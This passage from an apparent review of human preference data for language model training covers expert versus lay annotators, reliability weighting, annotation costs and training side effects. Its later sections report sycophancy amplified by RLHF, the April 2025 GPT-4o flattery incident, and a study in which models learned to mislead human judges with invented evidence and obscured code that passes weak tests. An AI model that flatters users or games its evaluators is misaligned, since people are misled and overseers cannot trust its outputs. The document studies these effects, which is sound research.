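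The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which can make the preferences look stronger than they were. For example, the writers' odds ratio of 8.16 for style means they chose the AI passage 74% of the time. The table converts all the ratios to percentages.

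| AI passage chosen for | By trained writers | By general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |

Before fine-tuning, the general readers mildly preferred the AI's prose, while the writers rejected it nearly three times out of four, so training on each group's preferences would have changed a model's writing in different ways. The writers also agreed with each other much more, with kappas of 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality, against 0.10 and 0.08 for the general readers. But the writers had trained in similar programmes and may simply share a taste, so their agreement doesn't prove that they were right.

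The writers seem to have objected to habits that fine-tuning could remove. A detector of AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more strongly the detector identified a passage as AI-written, the less the writers liked it. This effect was much weaker among general readers. Clichés explained about a sixth of the effect among the writers.

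*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons judges gave in a closely related study. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, sentence structure and how well a passage conveyed a character's inner life. A developer could learn far more about how to revise a passage from the writers' reasons than from their votes. Even so, in interviews after the study, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

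No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained one language model on experts' preferences and another on lay preferences for the same answers, and compared the two. MultiPref would make this possible, since it has both kinds of judgment on every pair. Both experts and lay people would have to judge the results, because each group may favour the model trained on its own kind of preferences. The reward model trained on professional writers' edits did no better than chance at predicting the votes of ordinary chatbot users, which hints at this problem.

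### Why three psychiatrists disagreed

Experts with similar training can disagree as much as lay people do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm.

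The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Disagreement was greater for responses that might encourage suicidal thoughts than for those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but only by 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

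Reliability was lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response stated the AI's limitations. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. When Expert A gave a response a 4, C almost always gave it a 2. Interviews showed that C gave high scores only if the response said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

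In general, Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, Expert B worried most about cold replies that would make people stop seeking help, and Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the experts holds. The evidence supports this conclusion at least for boundaries, where an average of 3 would have represented neither A's view nor C's.

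However, the low reliability may exaggerate the disagreement elsewhere. The measure drops when one expert is consistently stricter than the others, even if they all rank the responses in the same order. It also drops when the responses differ little in quality, which may have happened with the harm ratings. The paper says 5 was the best score on every scale, but takes C's harm averages of 4.73 and 4.78 as a sign that C saw more danger. If 5 was best, C saw very little danger, and so did the other two, whose averages must have been around 4 or higher.

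A developer could avoid part of the dispute over boundaries by splitting the question into narrower ones. It is easy to check whether a response states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help, and A and C would probably agree on both. They disagree about whether the AI statement should be compulsory. More psychiatric knowledge won't necessarily settle that, so someone has to decide it as a matter of policy.

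### Judges who disagree with themselves

Some ratings may not express a settled view. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion about and form other opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once, to see whether annotators do this too.

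PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, includes 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person rated both. In 20% of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers then studied 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the text was identical. They interpreted the texts and scores as showing that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases, including the greeting, and formed a preference on the spot in 14. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later seemed evasive.

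Wording also affected ratings. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version of it 0. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency didn't simply cancel out.

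But a consistent annotator isn't necessarily careful. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 will look consistent however the prompts are worded, so the filter may partly select strict judges. Removing annotators at random would also change the verdict on some close cases. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. They found that annotators' backgrounds and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it when hiring. They didn't compare experts with lay people, so their results don't show whether experts' preferences are more stable.

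### Weighting judges by their estimated reliability

Developers can also keep every judge but give more weight to those who seem more reliable. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each annotator's reliability while training the model, without knowing any of the correct answers. They treat each label as a mixture of knowledge and guesswork. If annotator $i$ chooses among $K$ labels for text $x$, the probability of label $y$ is

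$$P(y \mid x, i) = e_i\,P_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-e_i}{K}$$

where $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's own probability for the label and $e_i$ is the annotator's estimated expertise. At $e_i = 1$, the annotator's labels follow the model's probabilities, and at $e_i = 0$ they are random guesses. Training adjusts the model and all the expertise values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Each label's influence on the model is then multiplied by

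$$\frac{e_i\,P_\theta(y \mid x)}{e_i\,P_\theta(y \mid x) + (1-e_i)/K}$$

which is the estimated probability that the annotator wasn't guessing. Suppose there are four possible labels and an annotator picks one that the model considers only 10% likely. If the annotator's expertise is 0.9, the label keeps 78% of its normal influence. If it is 0.1, the label keeps 4%.

The REALM method raised a small model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% on Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled as personal attacks or not, when each comment had only one label. The labels came from a deliberate mix of the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate workers, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary workforce. The method made almost no difference on a dataset of emotions labelled by trained raters of similar quality.

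REALM works with fixed categories, not preferences between answers, and its estimates of expertise are least reliable when there are only two labels. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply a similar idea to comparisons. If the model gives the annotator's chosen answer a probability $p$ of being better, and the annotator's estimated reliability is $\eta$, the probability that the judgment is correct is

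$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Training moves the model's estimate $p$ towards $w$, and the average $w$ over an annotator's judgments becomes the new value of $\eta$, the annotator's estimated reliability. If $p$ is 0.1, a judgment from an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 moves the estimate towards 0.5, but one from an annotator with a reliability of 0.6 moves it only towards 0.14. This method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7.0 points and also improved training on MultiPref. Cao and colleagues estimated the reliability of individual annotators and did not compare models trained on expert and lay judgments.

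Both methods infer reliability from how well a person's judgments fit the patterns the model has learned. A single expert can stand out from several people who are guessing, because random guesses don't form a consistent pattern. But if most annotators share a misconception, the expert may look unreliable. Even so, REALM beat ordinary training in some simulations by Ghiasvand and colleagues in which two unreliable annotators outnumbered a reliable one and their errors tended towards the same wrong label.

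A method like this could also give little weight to Expert C's ratings of boundaries, even though C applied a clear standard. Weighting makes sense when annotators are trying to establish a fact or apply the developer's rules, but it can suppress minority views when they represent a divided public.

### Feedback that needs an expert

According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), reward models and automatic measures of quality already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further. That is a good reason to have experts judge medical facts or difficult code. It is a weaker reason to have them judge whether an answer is clear to ordinary readers, because those readers' reactions are what a reward model has to predict.

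How much an expert judge adds depends on the form of the feedback as well as the subject. An expert who only picks the better of two answers conveys at most one bit, and the choice may depend on presentation. An expert who marks a false sentence, finds the faulty step in a proof or corrects a dose provides information that most lay judges couldn't. So does an expert who writes grading criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench. Comparing tone and clarity usually doesn't require subject knowledge, and checking whether an answer follows a house style requires only training in the guidelines.

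A single answer can need several kinds of judge. When a parent asks about a baby's fever, a physician should check whether the answer recommends urgent care when it should and avoids dangerous drugs. Parents are better judges of whether a worried reader would notice the most important sentence, because the physician already knows which one it is.

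## What feedback costs

An annotator's wage is only part of the price of a judgment. The developer also pays the company that supplies the annotators, writes and tests guidelines, discards some of the work, and often has several people judge the same item. One usable item costs roughly

$$c = \frac{n\,t\,w\,(1+f)}{1-q} + \frac{G}{N}$$

- $t$ is the time per judgment in hours, and $w$ is the annotator's hourly pay.
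- $f$ is the vendor's or platform's fee as a fraction of that pay.
- $n$ is the number of people who judge each item.
- $q$ is the share of work that the developer rejects.
- $G$ is the cost of guidelines, pilot tests and management, spread over $N$ usable items.

Delay raises $q$ when comparisons go out of date before the developer can use them.

### One budget worked through

The table assumes a wage of 30 dollars an hour and uses times that CH-Wang and colleagues measured. Comparing two long answers took 419 seconds, and comparing them while also marking passages took 455. The last column uses a rate of 250 dollars an hour, which Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered experts in *Multimodal RewardBench* to build a test of reward models that handle images.

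The other figures also come from real projects. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) hired people to label TikTok comments, and a platform fee added a third to the wages. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) discarded 151 of 972 preference judgments, or 15.5%, for failed attention checks and similar problems. The total of 500,000 dollars is Lambert's approximate figure for a small preference data contract.

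| Cost in dollars | Comparison, 30 an hour | Comparison with marks, 30 an hour | Comparison with marks, 250 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's time | 3.49 | 3.79 | 31.60 |
| With a fee of one third | 4.66 | 5.06 | 42.13 |
| After rejecting 15.5% of the work | 5.51 | 5.99 | 49.88 |
| With three judges per pair | 16.54 | 17.96 | 149.63 |
| Pairs of answers for 500,000 dollars | 30,200 | 27,800 | 3,300 |

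Marking passages adds 9% to the cost, while using three judges per item triples it and using experts multiplies it by more than eight. The first places to look for savings are therefore who judges and how many people judge each item.

The real cost would be somewhat higher. CH-Wang and colleagues left out unusually long sessions, which may have included breaks that a developer would have to pay for. The table also omits the fixed costs $G$. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, a qualifying test and a pilot accounted for 31% of the wages but covered only 250 of the 5,000 comments. That share would be much smaller in a large contract.

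### Why the price per training pair misleads

A plain comparison costs $3.49 and gives one training pair. A comparison with marks costs $3.79 and gives about 10.4 pairs, including those made from the model's rewrites, which works out to about 36 cents per pair.

The cheap, rewritten pairs contain less human judgment than plain comparisons, in which a person has read both answers and chosen one. For a rewritten pair, a person has objected to a passage in the original, but nobody has checked that the new version is better. CH-Wang and colleagues warn that versions partway through the rewriting may be worse, because their style or aims no longer fit together. Training on these pairs with ordinary direct preference optimization sometimes made the model collapse, so the researchers used a related method designed for pairs of similar answers.

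It is fairer to compare what a fixed sum buys. At 30 dollars an hour, 1,000 dollars pays for 286 plain comparisons or 264 with marks. For 22 fewer comparisons, the developer gets about 2,500 marked passages, which is a good trade even if most of the extra pairs add little.

### Guidelines, rejected work and delay

Good guidelines can save more than they cost to develop. Yasunaga and colleagues ran several pilots and told annotators to look for major errors and omissions instead of debatable details. The share of correctness judgments on which all three annotators agreed rose from 61% to 75%. A developer who kept only unanimous items would need 19% fewer judgments for the same amount of data, saving about $93,000 on a $500,000 contract. Some of that gain may be illusory, though, since annotators who ignore small faults will agree more often without getting better at finding faults.

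Strict standards can also multiply the cost of each item. For questions on specialist knowledge and mathematics, three experts checked each solution that reached the right answer, and the team dropped 40% of those solutions for faulty reasoning, so it paid for five expert judgments per solution kept.

Lambert also describes delays and restrictions that a price list doesn't show. Vendors tend to favour large customers and famous names, so a new developer may have to wait. Some vendors have delivered the promised data only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. If a quarter of the comparisons arrive too late to use, each usable one costs a third more. Standard contract terms also often forbid customers to publish what they make with the data. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model.

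### The market for expert judgment

Demand has shifted from crowd work towards professional knowledge. Hakimi and colleagues paid crowdworkers 9 pounds an hour, which the platform Prolific calls a good rate. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised up to 400 dollars an hour for attorneys in October 2026. At that rate, a 455-second judgment costs 50.56 dollars before any fee. The top advertised rate is not a reliable measure of average pay, but it indicates how much developers will spend on the scarcest skills.

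Mercor, founded in 2023 as a maker of hiring software, now recruits such experts for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 614 million dollars, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. These figures come from a financial document seen by the technology news outlet The Information, whose report 茄子 (2026) summarized in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. About 91% of the revenue, or some 560 million dollars, came from developers of foundation models, who paid for testing models as well as training them.

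Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a dollar of pay costs its customers about $1.50. At that rate, the costs in the table would be an eighth higher. The company expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% in 2027. Unless more of its sales come from products that need less paid labour, customers will have to pay more for each hour of work or contractors will have to accept less.

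Whether the workers are contractors or employees also affects the price, because a vendor usually owes contractors fewer benefits. If treating the contractors as employees raised labour costs by 20%, a vendor with Mercor's costs would have to raise prices by about 13% to earn the same profit in dollars.

Relying on one vendor can cause delays. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost its work for Meta because of a data breach. Deeptune, which Mercor bought in July, designs simulated software in which a model can learn by completing tasks. When these simulations can check the result, developers may need fewer human judgments of the model's output, although someone still has to design the tasks and the checks.

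Investors expect demand to continue. Riley (2026) reported in November, in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, that Mercor planned to use its new funding to help sell evaluations of AI agents to other businesses. Mercor is also looking for customers among Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### Prices of human and AI labels

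In published estimates, an AI label costs between a tenth and less than a hundredth as much as a human one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the earliest of the comparisons cited here, used Google Cloud's price for human annotation. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) gives a price range for a single training example, and *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) has the latest figures.

| Source | Item | Human price | AI price |
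|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023 | Comparison of two summaries | 67 cents | 6 cents |
| *Balancing the Budget*, 2025 | Training example | 50 cents to 1 dollar | 0.1 to 1 cent |
| Hakimi and colleagues, April 2026 | Label on a short comment | 8.3 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Banerjee and colleagues, November 2026 | Preference pair, general help | 1.30 dollars | 1.02 cents |
| Banerjee and colleagues, November 2026 | Preference pair, summaries | 1.30 dollars | 1.94 cents |

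The rows don't show a trend in human prices, because the tasks differ and some of the estimates are old. The 2025 range, for example, comes from a 2021 paper. Banerjee and colleagues derived their $1.30 from the cost of a 2022 dataset in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, but their AI price covers writing the prompt and both answers as well as judging them. Judging accounts for almost all of the AI price, since the AI judge voted 32 times on each pair. One vote on a pair about general help cost about 0.03 cents.

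None of these human prices would pay for seven minutes of careful reading. At 30 dollars an hour, 1.30 dollars buys 156 seconds.

### Dividing a budget between people and AI

Banerjee and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, spending the same amount on either human or synthetic pairs. For 1,000 dollars they could buy 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. On general help, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within a few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data became competitive only at 13,000 dollars, when two of the three models passed their best synthetic result. On summaries, human data never caught up with synthetic data.

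A small amount of human data could make a model worse. Before Qwen-2.5-7B was trained on human preferences, an AI judge preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 41% of the time. After the model was trained on $300 worth of human preference pairs, the rate fell to 20%, and it took about $7,800 worth to recover. In another dataset, the human preferences were based on Reddit comment scores, and training on them left all three models worse than before.

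However, the synthetic and human-judged data differed in their answers as well as their judges. The synthetic answers came from a fairly recent model, while the human-judged summaries came from a 2020 dataset. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, so the synthetic data may have produced better results partly because it offered better answers to copy. An AI judge also scored the results, although it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

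Banerjee and colleagues found no benefit from mixing the two sources either. They spent 95% to 99% of the money on human data, but synthetic pairs are so cheap that they still made up 57% to 87% of the mixture on general help. They also mixed the pairs at random, so the test doesn't show whether people can help by judging the pairs that AI gets wrong.

Other researchers have also had people label only selected pairs, including Miranda and colleagues in *Hybrid Preferences*. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labelled all the pairs and people then labelled a chosen few. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs in an Anthropic dataset, and from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7% of those in a summary dataset.

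The first result looks too good to have come from ordinary crowd judgments. Banerjee and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 63% for Anthropic's helpfulness data. At that rate, even a perfect prediction of the majority view would match a single judge at most 75.5% of the time. The test labels were probably much cleaner than the judgments a developer would normally buy, so the saving could be smaller in practice.

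Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, choose which labels to buy by estimating the error in each AI label:

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

Here $p$ is a small AI labeller's estimate of the probability that a particular person prefers the first answer, and $\mu$ is the average estimate from three stronger models. If both are 0.9, the expected error is 0.09. If the labeller's estimate is 0.9 and the stronger models average 0.5, the expected error rises to 0.41, so a human label on that pair is much more useful. The method can also prioritize people whose preferences the AI predicts badly.

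Training on a mixture of 20% true labels and 80% AI labels closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices for general help, this mixture would cost about 27 cents per comparison, a fifth of the all-human price. But the people were simulated, and the stronger models might have closed some of the gap by labelling the pairs themselves, for far less money.

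AI labels can also free human time for testing. Hakimi and colleagues paid 28 dollars to have GPT-5.2 label nearly 26,000 comments as hostile to immigrants or not. Classifiers trained on these labels beat those trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost 316 dollars. The advantage appeared only when GPT-5.2 answered the same two yes-or-no questions as the human annotators. The researchers still had people label the 1,200 comments used for development and testing, but the AI labels spared people from reading thousands of hateful comments.

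According to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage despite these savings, even though AI preferences perform comparably in academic work.

### More items or more work on each

Paying several people to judge the same item is often a poor use of a training budget. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied labels of emotions in conversation and found that spreading judgments over more items was better in all 15 budget settings, significantly so in 14. A second extra vote on an item improved predictions about a third as much as the first. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found that search models ranked results better when a fixed number of labels covered more queries. In evaluation, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also got more stable rankings from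 judging twice as many documents once each.

With one judge per pair instead of three, the 500,000-dollar budget would buy about 90,700 plain comparisons instead of 30,200. Having several people judge a small sample is a sensible compromise, because it is enough to find unclear guidelines and careless annotators. None of these three studies trained a chatbot on preferences, though, and HelpSteer2's careful multiple ratings produced a much better reward model than its single-rated predecessor did.

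A developer can also put more work into choosing the answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse comparisons in which a judge picks the best of $N$ answers and training pairs it with a rejected one. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's answers that are no better than $y$. If the rejected answer is a separate random draw and no single answer is common, their result simplifies to

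$$r(y) = (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

An answer at the 90th percentile scores 0.59 above one at the median when $N = 2$ and 4.1 above it when $N = 8$, so each comparison gives a clearer signal with the larger $N$. But with $N = 8$ the winner falls in the bottom half of the model's answers only 0.4% of the time, compared with 25% for $N = 2$, so the reward model learns less about ordinary answers. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when they are cheap.

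This advice needs adjusting for human judges because the analysis counts picking the best of eight answers as one label, but a person has to read all eight, which could take several times as long as reading two. Much of the benefit could disappear unless a cheap model narrows the choice first.

More detailed marking also takes more time. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), people judging translations typically spent 34 seconds per paragraph marking errors, and 49 seconds under an older scheme that also required them to classify each error. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) offer a formal way to divide a budget between correct labels and comparisons. Their method chooses the mix that gives the most precise statistical estimate, though that mix won't necessarily train the best model.

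### When detail is the cheaper choice

Detailed feedback is cheaper if it reduces the number of judgments needed by a larger factor than it raises the cost of each one. The table gives the break-even point for four changes.

| Change | Cost per judgment | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Marking passages while comparing long answers | 1.09 times | 8% |
| Classifying marked translation errors | 1.44 times | 31% |
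| Writing a critique instead of comparing short summaries | 3 times | 66% |
| Replacing a lay comparison with an expert's comparison and marks | 9 times | 89% |

Marks are therefore most attractive on long answers. They are also good value when the task needs an expert, because a plain comparison would also mean paying the expert's high hourly rate. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest testing even cheaper versions, such as having annotators read only one answer or mark only the one or two passages they feel most strongly about.

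An AI judge's votes cost almost nothing. Where the judge is reliable, detailed human feedback is worth buying only if it points out something the AI would have missed, such as a wrong dose or a faulty step.

Reusing expert feedback can greatly reduce its cost per answer. The physicians who corrected grading criteria for ClinAlign spent 5.4 minutes per question, which would cost about 22 dollars at 250 dollars an hour. A list of criteria that is used only once costs as much as six lay comparisons. If a grader applies the list to eight answers in each of five training passes, the physicians' time costs 56 cents per answer.

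## How the kind of feedback changes model behaviour

Training on human judgments reinforces whatever features annotators favour, including ones they never meant to reward. Suppose annotators compare long answers with short ones, and the long answer wins 60% of the time regardless of quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. A reward model that fits these comparisons adds 0.405 to the score of every long answer.

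The ideal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of giving a long answer by $e^{0.405/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty on drift. If long and short answers are equally good, the share of long answers after training is as follows:

| $\beta$ | Reference model gives 50% long answers | Reference model gives 10% long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 30% |
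| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |

When training only lightly penalises drift from the starting model, the policy gives almost only long answers, even though short ones won four comparisons in ten. Using the reward model to choose the best of several answers has the same effect. If half of all answers are long and all are equally good, a reward model that favours length will choose a long answer from a set of eight 255 times in 256.

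Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ has some feature and 0 if it doesn't. The change in how often the feature appears is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g(x,y),\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)$$

The covariance is positive when answers with the feature get larger weights $e^{r/\beta}$ on average than answers without it. The feature then becomes more common, whatever the reason for the larger weights. When $\beta$ is small, a few answers with extremely high scores dominate the weights, so average scores can be misleading. For example, flattery could spread even if flattering answers scored worse on average, provided a few scored exceptionally well.

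### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of this in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and the next day began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

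The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest shift in weights can be enough to cause that. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 0.5 above a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.8 above the correction. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the correction still wins by 0.11. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.02. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

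The company's early assessment was that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one of several changes that may have combined to cause the sycophancy, though each had looked beneficial by itself. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

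The A/B test was a poor check on this change. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it rewarded much the same immediate approval as the new training signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The company also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results look good.

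### How much annotators reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already found the same tendency in paid annotators' judgments. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, then used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, although truthfulness helped too.

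The researchers also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a convincing answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

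Using the same reward model to choose among up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy. Reinforcement learning increased two kinds, including one that the first method had reduced. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Meta, suggests that the bias in human preferences is real but uneven. Because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, the study used an AI grader to assess both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. It covered three datasets: Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons, votes by users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries to capture diverse values.

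| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer's share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made false claims about morality or relationships, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was more agreeable 23.4 points more often than it was less agreeable. The gap was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and -2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback doesn't teach flattery in general, and that the effect depends on who judges, what they see and what instructions they get.

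The effect can still be harmful, because a 59% win rate is almost the same as in the example of long answers. A reward model could learn when agreement is justified, but only if the data include enough cases where it isn't. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, public reward models gave agreeing answers higher average scores than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

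Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since that person may share the mistake. This would make thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users riskier than judgments by independent annotators, but they haven't tested it.

Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from before instruction tuning to final release. Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user objected to a correct answer, base models mostly kept it, while every later version gave way more often, including those trained only to imitate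 examples. Human preferences therefore can't explain all of that increase.

Sycophancy can also rise without further training. Across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, putting a matching user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) caution in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that studies of sycophancy don't check how people perceive the answers, so a response that a grader marks as fawning may not seem fawning to users.

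### Confident errors and convincing ones

Annotators can also reward an answer for sounding right. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports a study in which one group of crowdworkers gave answers an overall score while another marked specific errors. Refusals reduced the overall score most, and factual errors reduced it much less.

The researchers then told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), although better answers may simply sound more assured. Llama 2 was more assertive than other models with similar quality scores, which might be an effect of RLHF, but the models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

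Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training makes the problem worse in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes for each program. For the story questions, the researchers tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on judgments of similar answers.

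| Task | Change in approval, in points | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved. On the stories, they learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. Their programs became harder to read, and passed the simple tests people tend to write but failed more difficult ones.

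A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious faults in this experiment. It reports that the reward model never saw the story, so it couldn't check answers against it, and that the model in training saw such a short extract that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore teach the model to sound right, but hardly to answer correctly. When the critics gave both models the full story and used a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They repeated only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study.

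The original results are therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. They are better evidence of what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth, as in Kongsilp's customer-service simulations.

### Length, formatting, refusals and variety

Length is the most familiar of these side effects. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings from the late-2023 PRISM dataset. Among replies to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. Lists and headings added 1.93 points. The median reply had only 57 words, so some of the preference for length was probably a reasonable wish for more information.

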